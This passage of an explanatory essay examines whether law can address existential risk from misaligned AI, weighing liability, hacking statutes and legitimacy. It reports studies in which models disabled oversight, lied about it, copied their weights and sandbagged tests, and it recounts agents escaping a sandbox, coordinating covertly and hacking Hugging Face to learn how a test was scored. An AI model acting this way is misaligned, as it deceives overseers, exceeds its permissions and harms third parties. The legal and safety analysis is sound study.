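# Can Law Address the Existential Risk from Misaligned AI?

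## What is misalignment, and how could it end in an existential catastrophe?

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Some researchers fear that a future system far more capable than people, pursuing goals nobody intended, could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to influence the future. They class this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and technology leaders signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers consider the danger remote. There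 is also disagreement about whether law can do anything about it, and proposals range from ordinary damages claims to safety statutes, constitutional provisions and legal rules built into the AI systems themselves.

Here, a system's goal means the outcome that its outputs tend to bring about, whether or not the system is conscious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for governments that drew on over 100 experts, describes a simple case. Researchers gave AI systems feedback based on whether human evaluators judged their answers to be right. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators but no better at being correct. The training increased approval, which was all the feedback captured, but failed in its purpose of producing true answers.

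Loss of control, a separate idea, is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Definitions differ on how lasting the situation must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escapes its restrictions for a weekend before engineers find it and switch it off could fall under the European wording but not theirs.

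Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) stresses that either can occur without the other. An early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and ruin a user was misaligned, but it remained under human control. People could also lose control without misalignment if someone instructed a perfectly obedient system to undermine everyone else's control, or if a society handed over so many decisions to AI that it could no longer take them back.

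### From an unintended goal to a catastrophe

The argument has four steps, and the evidence for them gets weaker as it proceeds. First, training may give a system goals that nobody intended. Second, most goals give a system reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Third, a capable enough system could succeed at both despite human opposition. Fourth, people could not undo the result.

Unintended goals are the best documented part of the argument. Developers adjust a model until its outputs score well rather than writing its goals into it directly, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. The score may be an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted, as with the evaluators above, which researchers call goal misspecification. A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the score is sound, which they call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent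 to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old location instead. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback that mistakenly rewards the wrong thing. The coin agent's habit is far simpler than the durable, far-reaching goals that the rest of the argument requires, and it remains open whether faults like these grow into such goals.

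The claim about shutdown and resources is called instrumental convergence. According to the magazine New Humanist, a superintelligent system would seek resources and remove obstacles whatever its goal, and humans could be both. The system would not need to be hostile to act this way, because it cannot complete a task once people have switched it off, and money, computing power and access help with almost any task.

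Laboratory work gives this partial support. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what the experimenters presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers when it had the opportunity. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests when the experimenters told them that high scores would bring restrictions. These situations were staged, and the "at all costs" prompt came close to asking for the result. The experiments show that current models can behave this way. The claim that most goals would lead a system to do so without prompting is theoretical, and nobody has tested it in general form.

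To succeed against determined human opposition, an AI would also need to deceive people, plan far ahead, evade monitoring and keep running after people try to stop it, and it would have to combine these abilities outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not do this. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Part of this judgement is now out of date. The same review noted that the length of task an agent could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days before anyone raised the alarm, according to the news site Common Dreams. Even so, overpowering governments is much harder than breaking into one company, and the case that AI could do it relies on extrapolation.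 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extrapolate furthest. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nothing caps AI at the human level, and that the goals set in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself, according to a summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The risk also depends heavily on what people allow a system to access. An agent that can't use the internet or spend money has few means of causing harm, whatever its goals. But Scribner (2026) points out in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that agents become more useful with every permission. This creates commercial pressure to give them wider access.

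There is no direct evidence that a catastrophe would be irreversible, and there could hardly be any before the event. Extinction is permanent by definition. For lesser outcomes, the argument is that the abilities that let a system escape correction once would let it resist every later attempt. A sceptic can answer that warnings would come before a catastrophe. Some panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expected smaller disasters first, which would prompt governments to impose protective rules in time. This is a central disagreement, and perhaps the most important one for law, because legislatures mostly act after accidents. One reason not to rely on such warnings is that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous tendency may not appear where people are looking for it.

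### How likely experts think it is

The figure in the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) comes from a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). Surveys of researchers have produced similar numbers in answer to different questions, and press accounts tend to conflate them.

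The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled authors at leading AI venues since 2016. It asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the main version of the question sets no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reports the figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Two other groups of experts answered questions about disasters short of extinction, one for the Forecasting Research Institute and one for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

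| Who, and when | What the figure measures | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | By 2100, an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
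| 272 experts, late 2025 | By 2030, a catastrophe such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, with business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of 24 separate risks | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
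| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, undated | AI goes "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% | New Humanist |

Individual answers vary widely around the averages. Answers to the 2023 question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In the 2024 round, about half the researchers gave at least 10% and a quarter gave at least 25%, according to Portfolio. Only a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and it thinks that staff of the frontier developers, who now publish less, are probably underrepresented. Estimates depend a lot on who answers. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before it began.

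Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that survey questions about extinction promote the idea they ask about. AI Impacts' *FAQ* maintains that misconceptions about the project's method have led people to underestimate how robust and credible it is. The 2024 figures that Portfolio reports suggest that the exact wording mattered little, since the mean was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% across three versions taken together. But every version mentions extinction or something close to it, so the comparison can't show whether raising the subject affects the answers. When another survey put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person can put the danger at 10% and still worry more about disinformation this year.

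None of these numbers is based on a record of past cases. When Hinton gave his own, he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Hubinger calling the risk from present models low; his estimate is about systems that do not exist yet. The figures are best read as evidence that many informed people do not rule the outcome out. They are not reliable enough for a cost-benefit calculation in which it matters whether the true value is 1% or 10%.

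Sceptics dispute different steps of this argument. New Humanist reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and at the time chief AI scientist at Meta, put the probability of such a catastrophe below that of an asteroid strike. He has argued for years that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a very capable machine need not have it. This is a fair reply to stories about power-hungry robots, but instrumental convergence requires only a goal and some means of reaching it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has emphasised unreliable systems in wide use, and the people who misuse them, more than superintelligence. Others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, a position that becomes harder to defend with each year of progress, though progress so far does not refute it. Still others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour early, but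 Bengio and colleagues note that penalising evasive behaviour in training can instead produce outputs that get past the monitor. Some also object that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and environmental damage today, but that objection concerns priorities and does not affect the probability of catastrophe.

### What the argument means for law

Three features of such a catastrophe matter to law. First, the harm may be irreversible, in which case there may be nobody left to compensate and no court to order compensation. Second, it has no precedent, so insurers have no claims record to help them set prices and legislators have no past accident to learn from. Third, its immediate cause may be an AI system, which the law does not treat as a person. A judge cannot fine or imprison software and has to look for a human being or a company behind it. That is already difficult with today's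 AI agents, because when many of them interact, it can be hard to establish when and how something went wrong.

Lawyers distinguish between ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs (licences, audits, bans), and ex post rules, which apply after it (damages, punishment). Road traffic law uses both. Drivers must pass a test before they drive and can be sued for compensation after a crash, and the prospect of being sued makes some of them more careful. That prospect is a much weaker deterrent against an existential catastrophe, since nobody would be left to sue. Ex ante rules avoid this problem, but somebody must decide what to require without precedent, before the danger has taken a definite form. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work and delaying may leave people unprotected.

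The word "constitutional" has three meanings in this debate. Constitutional law creates a state's institutions, limits their powers and protects rights. Constitutional design means arranging institutions so that others can check those who hold power, and people now apply the idea to AI companies as well as states. A model constitution is a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI model to behave, and the developer uses it in training. OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. The developer can rewrite the document, and no court will enforce it unless a statute, contract or other rule of law gives it legal force.

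## Why is misalignment a legal problem as well as a technical one?

An engineer can describe misalignment as a fault in training. Lawyers ask who bears the loss when that fault injures a stranger, what the instructions left unsaid, whether a court could hold anyone responsible, and who had the right to choose the system's goals. Each question leads to a different account of what kind of problem misalignment is, and an incident in July 2026 is documented well enough to test all of them.

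### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed a break-in to its servers and attributed the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks for the test.

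The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet except for one controlled link. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), they got out on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face two days later. Hugging Face noticed the breach around 13 or 14 July and went to law enforcement before anyone knew where the attack came from, according to the law firm Foley Hoag's analysis on Mondaq. The agents took about 17,000 actions without human direction.

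OpenAI has called this the most severe activity of its kind it has found from its models. It traced the attack mainly to an unreleased research model and blamed "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

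According to early accounts, including Foley Hoag's, the agents were looking for the answer key to their test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave a similar account at a panel in Washington, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panel*. He said the agents wanted to know how OpenAI was evaluating them because they feared it would detect their cheating. "Feared" is best read as shorthand for what the agents wrote and did.

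The episode closely fits the definition of misalignment, because OpenAI wanted to measure an ability and the agents pursued the score instead. OpenAI regained control and has since decommissioned the research model, so the episode was not a loss of control in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use. It was one of several such incidents. OpenAI has said that its agents affected dozens of third parties, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, and Anthropic, Meta and Google have each disclosed break-ins by their own models.

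### A cost that developers do not bear

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the standard example is a factory that pollutes a river other people use. The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies the idea to AI in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. A black swan, as the writer Nassim Taleb uses the term, is an extreme event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that AI could cause such events across a whole society and that the market will not prevent them. In his view, laboratories spend too little on safety because they are under pressure to outpace their rivals and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems do. As evidence he cites a count in which about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety.

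Kolt doubts that politics corrects this by default. People, including legislators, tend to overlook rare disasters, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss whatever seems improbable or is hard to measure. When Kolt wrote, the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, and he complained that the bills of the time dealt mostly with immediate harms such as bias.

The July incident illustrates this externality. OpenAI stood to learn from the test, while Hugging Face, which had no part in it, had to contain and investigate a break-in. Foley Hoag quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called costs that a laboratory's test imposes on third parties "a classic externality". In other respects the case fits Kolt's description badly, because the harm fell on one identifiable company and the company that caused it is known and wealthy. OpenAI also bore part of the cost itself. It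 gave up a research model, and it later scrapped the planned October release of another, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of a task. Kolt's claim is therefore defensible only if it means that developers bear some of the cost of misalignment but much less than all of it.

Even in an extinction, which would kill a developer's owners and staff, nearly all of the loss would fall on other people. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people. The expected loss is eight million lives, of which a company with 5,000 employees accounts for five. If the project succeeds, the company and its investors keep a share of the profit far larger than five in eight million.

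One weakness of the externality argument is that it assumes developers see the risk and discount it because others will suffer. Some developers may believe the risk is close to zero. Holding them liable for a catastrophe would then do little to change their behavior, because they do not expect one. How far damages could still work is a question for liability law.

### Instructions that never cover every case

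Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare misalignment to a problem that economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to act on her behalf, and writes a contract that rewards him for doing so. Ideally, she would write what economists call a complete contingent contract, which states what he must do in every possible circumstance. But human contracts are always incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything and writing down even what they can foresee would cost too much. In AI training, the reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour, takes the place of the contract. It too leaves out many situations or scores them wrongly, and *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) treats these gaps as analogous to those in contracts.

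Lawyers are interested in why incomplete contracts work tolerably well between people. They work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A removal firm's contract need not forbid the movers to drive across the neighbour's lawn to save time. The movers already know not to, and if they do it anyway, a court will not accept the contract's silence as an excuse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that researchers should not rely on ever longer lists of instructions. They propose studying how AI could reproduce the human ability to interpret an incomplete instruction in light of law and custom.

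*Acting with AI* (2026), a study of liability for AI agents, retells a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and after the organisers threatened to bar him, he spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had not forbidden the agent to buy a sponsorship, but a human assistant would have understood that she needed to ask first.

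The same interpretation partly fits the July incident. A human tester hired to attack a practice system knows without being told that other companies' servers are off limits. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps that people left in their instructions.

But if Mehta's account is right, the agents had registered, in some functional sense, that they were cheating, because they tried to learn whether anyone would detect it. Supplying the missing term would then not have helped much, since they had already registered what it prohibited and did it anyway. Kolt divides the alignment problem into specifying the right goal and making sure that the system pursues it. The comparison with contracts helps explain specification, but it is less useful when a system has learned a different goal from the one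 its training rewarded, as the coin-collecting agent did.

Enforcement also differs between people and AI agents. People keep to the unwritten terms of a contract partly from habit and decency, and partly because someone can sue or dismiss them if they do not. An AI agent has no savings to lose, and a system capable enough to threaten everyone could presumably evade any penalty people devised. It would therefore have to follow the unwritten terms without the threat of a penalty.

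### Nobody for the law to address

Legal duties fall on human beings and on organisations such as companies. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), surveys two thousand years of non-human legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, acts in the world itself but has no legal status, and sometimes nobody can identify a human who answers for it.

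Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that copyright, free speech and criminal law sometimes base liability on what the person who caused the harm intended. They argue that present AI systems do not have intentions in the way that people do. If liability continues to depend on intention, a company that gives a task to software may escape liability that it would have faced had an employee done the same work.

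Computer crime shows the gap most clearly. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. One offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. In July, OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, but it is difficult to find anyone who intended this. OpenAI's engineers intended to run a test. The agents may have behaved purposefully, but a prosecutor cannot charge them. A company can commit crimes, but courts ordinarily attribute to it the intentions of its people, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to break in.

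Lawyers disagree about whether there is a way round this. Ballard Spahr (2026), an American law firm, points to a part of the Act that uses a standard of recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. On this view, a company that deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside world might be liable. The commentary *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* replies that recklessness in the Act applies only to the damage, so these offences still require someone to have got in intentionally.

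The reply seems to be the better reading, despite the precedents that Ballard Spahr cites. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and damaged them without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car. Both defendants meant to reach the computers and only the results were accidental, whereas with Hugging Face the entry itself was accidental. Still, when Ballard Spahr wrote in August 2026, no court had ruled on how the Act applies to frontier models, and a judge could take a broader view. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has considered an AI agent under hacking law. The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes the result as being that the agent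 cannot violate the law, but its user might. That helps more when a user sent the agent to the computer it entered than when nobody did.

The same difficulty arises in Britain. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who intends to gain access and knows the access is unauthorised.

Enforcement policy has taken the same approach. A June 2026 executive order tells the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The order targets people who use agents as tools, but an agent that strays during a test is not obviously anyone's tool. In September, FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue those who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to the Los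 Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). That would exclude developers whose agents went astray by accident, which is the case that matters for misalignment.

Ayres and Balkin would close the gap in two ways. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human defendant's liability would depend on what they knew or wanted, courts would instead judge whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had behaved reasonably. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law allows for honest mistakes mainly to protect human freedom and to avoid deterring people from lawful activity, and that software has no freedom to protect.

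They work this out for defamation and copyright but not for hacking, and extending it to hacking is awkward. The defendant in a criminal trial would be an engineer or executive who could go to prison, and it would be a large step to imprison someone for an intention that only a program is presumed to have had. Speakers at the Washington panel warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer merely because its agent had done something unlawful. The proposal fits civil claims and regulatory penalties better. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a related approach that would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for specified legal purposes, while keeping responsibility with people and companies and not making the system a legal person.

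The legal gap over intention may matter less for catastrophic risk than the attention it has received suggests. A legislature that fears a disastrous escape does not have to require proof that anybody wanted one. It can forbid the earlier human decision, such as running a dangerous model in an insecure sandbox, and whoever made that decision can be identified.

### Who may choose the values

Even if engineers solved misalignment, everyone else would still have to live with the goals that developers and users had chosen. The remaining problem would be legitimacy, or what right a company has to choose the values of systems that affect people who never agreed to them.

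Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include the designer, the user and "others affected by the agent's behavior" among the people whose values a system ought to reflect. Their list does not settle what should happen when those people disagree, as they often will. Political institutions exist largely to resolve such disagreements in a way that the losers can accept.

The contested value judgment in July was how much risk to impose on strangers for the sake of knowledge. There was a real case for taking some risk, because developers need to find out how well a model can hack, and they can't learn that from a model that refuses to try. But OpenAI alone weighed the benefit against the danger, and nobody outside the company was in a position to object. Hendrix reports that many observers thought OpenAI was calling the incident "unprecedented" to shift the blame to its AI and away from the executives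 and engineers who had created the circumstances.

Government oversight did not cover the decision either. In CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), Brennan described an American policy that gives officials 30 days to review a model before release, but the models in this case were still in development. Delangue objected to concentrating powerful AI "behind closed doors" in a few organisations. He wants companies to have to disclose attacks by their agents, including what engineers asked the agents to do and what steps the agents took. He also wants more models released openly so that defenders can use them. Hugging Face had relied on an open model in its own defence after commercial models refused to analyse the attack.

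He has a commercial interest in open models because his company builds its business on them, though that does not make him wrong. Disclosure would give outsiders information to assess. Wider access is a more doubtful answer to catastrophic risk. It gives more people the power to decide, but it also increases the number who might build or release a misaligned system, which is dangerous if a single one could do irreversible damage.

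Businesses make value-laden choices every day without holding a vote. A carmaker, for example, decides how heavy its cars will be, which affects pedestrians. But safety regulation already limits what the carmaker may decide, and no carmaker's decision could cause human extinction, which nobody could opt out of. These differences weaken a sceptic's argument that AI developers should be treated like other businesses. The sceptic has a stronger objection, that legitimate decisions are not always safe. An elected legislature might choose to speed up AI development despite the risks. Concern about legitimacy is therefore a reason to change who decides, but it doesn't guarantee that the new decision-makers will be more careful.

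### Does existing law already suffice?

Delangue is among those who doubt that any of this calls for much new law, and his view carries some weight because he heads the company that the agents attacked. In August he told CBS that cyberattacks "need to stay illegal", and asked policymakers to think about the legal framework for this new kind of risk. Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* that by mid-September he was arguing that existing cyber laws were probably sufficient.

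Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, took a similar view. He told the Washington panel that legal liability can depend on the company's conduct, regardless of what went on in the model. Negligence requires only a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions and a resulting injury. Product liability might apply if an AI system counts as a product, and the FTC can act against unfair business practices. None of these routes requires anyone to have intended a break-in, so a victim may still have a remedy despite the gap in criminal hacking law.

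CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), however, reports that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes the opposite view to Delangue, arguing in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the incident exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

For harm on the scale of the July attack, Delangue has a reasonable case. But ordinary law could work there only because the victim survived and could bring a claim, investigators could trace the attack to its source, and the company responsible was still in business and had money.

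Some of these conditions were not reliably met even in 2026. OpenAI did not name itself publicly until 21 July. Victims cannot take prompt legal action over attacks they have not discovered, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them, according to the Ballard Spahr alert. The Australian government has criticised OpenAI for waiting almost three months to report that one of its agents had got into a government health statistics site.

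As the harm grows, the conditions fail one after another. A long power cut across a continent would leave many claimants, but the losses might exceed what any company could pay. After a permanent loss of control, courts might still operate, but they could not order anyone to undo the loss. After extinction, there would be no claimants or courts.

A modified version of the view that existing law suffices is still defensible. Small and large failures may have the same causes, such as a badly sealed sandbox or monitoring that nobody watches. If courts and regulators consistently punish the small failures, developers will fix those causes, and large failures will become less likely. Much of safety law works this way. But it depends on the disputed assumption that minor incidents come first, and on those incidents coming to light and someone acting on them. In the first months after July, there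 was little evidence that anyone would act. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September, and some legal experts expected any criminal case to face an extremely high burden. Delangue's claim is plausible for cyberattacks, which were his subject, but it did not address existential risk.

### Four diagnoses, four remedies

If the problem is that developers do not bear the harm their risks cause, the remedy is to change their incentives, through damages after harm occurs or rules that apply beforehand. Kolt favours acting in advance. He would have regulators try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several unrelated measures so that one error does not defeat them all, choose measures that can scale with the technology, keep testing new ones, and give worst cases more weight than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does.

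Viewing misalignment as an incomplete contract gives reason to change the systems as well as the incentives. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws, so that the law supplies many of the terms a user forgets to state. This assumes that engineers can make a system follow rules reliably, which is a large part of the technical problem they have yet to solve.

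A different remedy is needed when the law has no person to hold responsible for an agent's harmful act. Ayres and Balkin would change the standard of fault so that the act can be connected to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes registering every agent, including those created by other agents, so that investigators can trace the chain back to the responsible person. A Senate bill announced in October 2026 would make both the builders and the operators of agents liable when those agents hack. Such measures help courts identify who is responsible, but they make an agent safer only if that person can control it.

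A company could accept all of these reforms, pay for every injury and build agents that never broke a law, and still decide in private what its systems valued on questions the law doesn't settle. Concern about legitimacy is therefore a reason to create institutions that give the public influence over model constitutions and provide outside checks on the people who write them.

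## Can liability for harm deter a catastrophe?

If developers take too much risk because most of the harm would fall on strangers, one remedy is to make them pay for that harm. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, already does this for car crashes and medical malpractice. The prospect of paying damages makes people more careful, and it can also persuade them to give up an activity whose risks to others outweigh its benefits.

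In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that tort law should be the main legal tool against catastrophic AI risk. He contrasts AI with climate change, where a tax works better because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage and nobody can trace a flood to one car. AI systems differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and when one causes harm, investigators can often identify it and the company behind it. Liability also doesn't require officials to know how to make a model safe, because it leaves that problem to the developers, who have most of the expertise.

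### What a victim has to prove

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law. To prove negligence, the victim has to point to something a careful developer would have done differently. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil argues that this will be very hard while nobody knows how to build a reliably safe model. He adds that courts examine how people carry out an activity, but rarely whether they should have done it at all. After a crash, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, but not whether her trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. In his view, a court would likewise not consider whether a company should have built its model.

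Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, thinks this is wrong. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Releasing a model could be negligent for the same reason. He also found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. He seems to be right about the doctrine, but the victim still has to show that the precautions were inadequate. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, Weil doubts that OpenAI was clearly unreasonable to test models with weakened refusals.

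Product liability offers little help. It generally requires a commercial sale, which rules out accidents during internal tests, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. A victim who claims that a design was faulty usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is much the same problem as in negligence.

An employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. Weil writes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* (2026) that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. This rule does not cover AI agents, because they are not employees and have no legal duties to breach.

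Extending the employer's rule to AI systems would probably not cover the case that most worries people who fear a misaligned superintelligence, in which a system pursues a goal that it acquired in training and that nobody assigned. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resembled the first bouncer, because they were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had set as their goal. A system pursuing a goal that nobody assigned would resemble the second.

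### Keepers of wild animals

Weil prefers strict liability, under which defendants must pay for harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting and crop dusting, which are uncommon and carry a large risk even when everybody takes care. A similar rule covers keepers of wild animals. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour owes you compensation even if he took reasonable precautions.

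A tiger's keeper can strengthen the cage but cannot make the animal harmless, and the law makes him bear the remaining risk. Weil sees frontier AI the same way. In July, agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment even though the company had isolated it, written rules against such conduct and trained its models to follow them. Weil believes that judges could add frontier AI to the list of abnormally dangerous activities without departing far from precedent, but he does not expect them to do so unprompted.

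Strict liability would also reward precautions that are not yet standard practice, such as new safety research or a six-month delay, because a developer would gain from anything that prevents more harm than it costs. Under negligence, a developer is largely safe from lawsuits if it does what careful companies already do.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that models also benefit people who never pay the developer. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, may help many more defenders than attackers. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit may withhold a model that society would be better off having. Weil replies that governments can reward such benefits directly through grants and prizes. The objection is convincing for ordinary hacking tools but much weaker for models that could cause extinction, because few side benefits could justify a serious chance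 of it.

### A firm can lose only what it has

Neither rule works well when the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay, because the threat of damages then doesn't fully deter the defendant. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing one billion people. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths would amount to a loss of $10 quadrillion. Multiplied by its probability, that is an expected harm of $100 billion. Now suppose that the developer is worth $1 trillion. It cannot lose more than that, however many people die, so its expected liability is at most $10 million, or 0.01% of the expected harm. Removing the risk would therefore be worth up to $100 billion to society but only $10 million to the firm. Strict liability and courts that made no mistakes would not close this gap, and it would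 be even wider if the courts might not survive the catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can make matters worse when an accident would bankrupt the developer. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but is more profitable. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the firm, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the firm took reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing. Negligence has this advantage only if juries can recognise which choice was the careful one.

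He also warns that after a first disaster, a company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose and may race to build something even more powerful in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Damages for near misses

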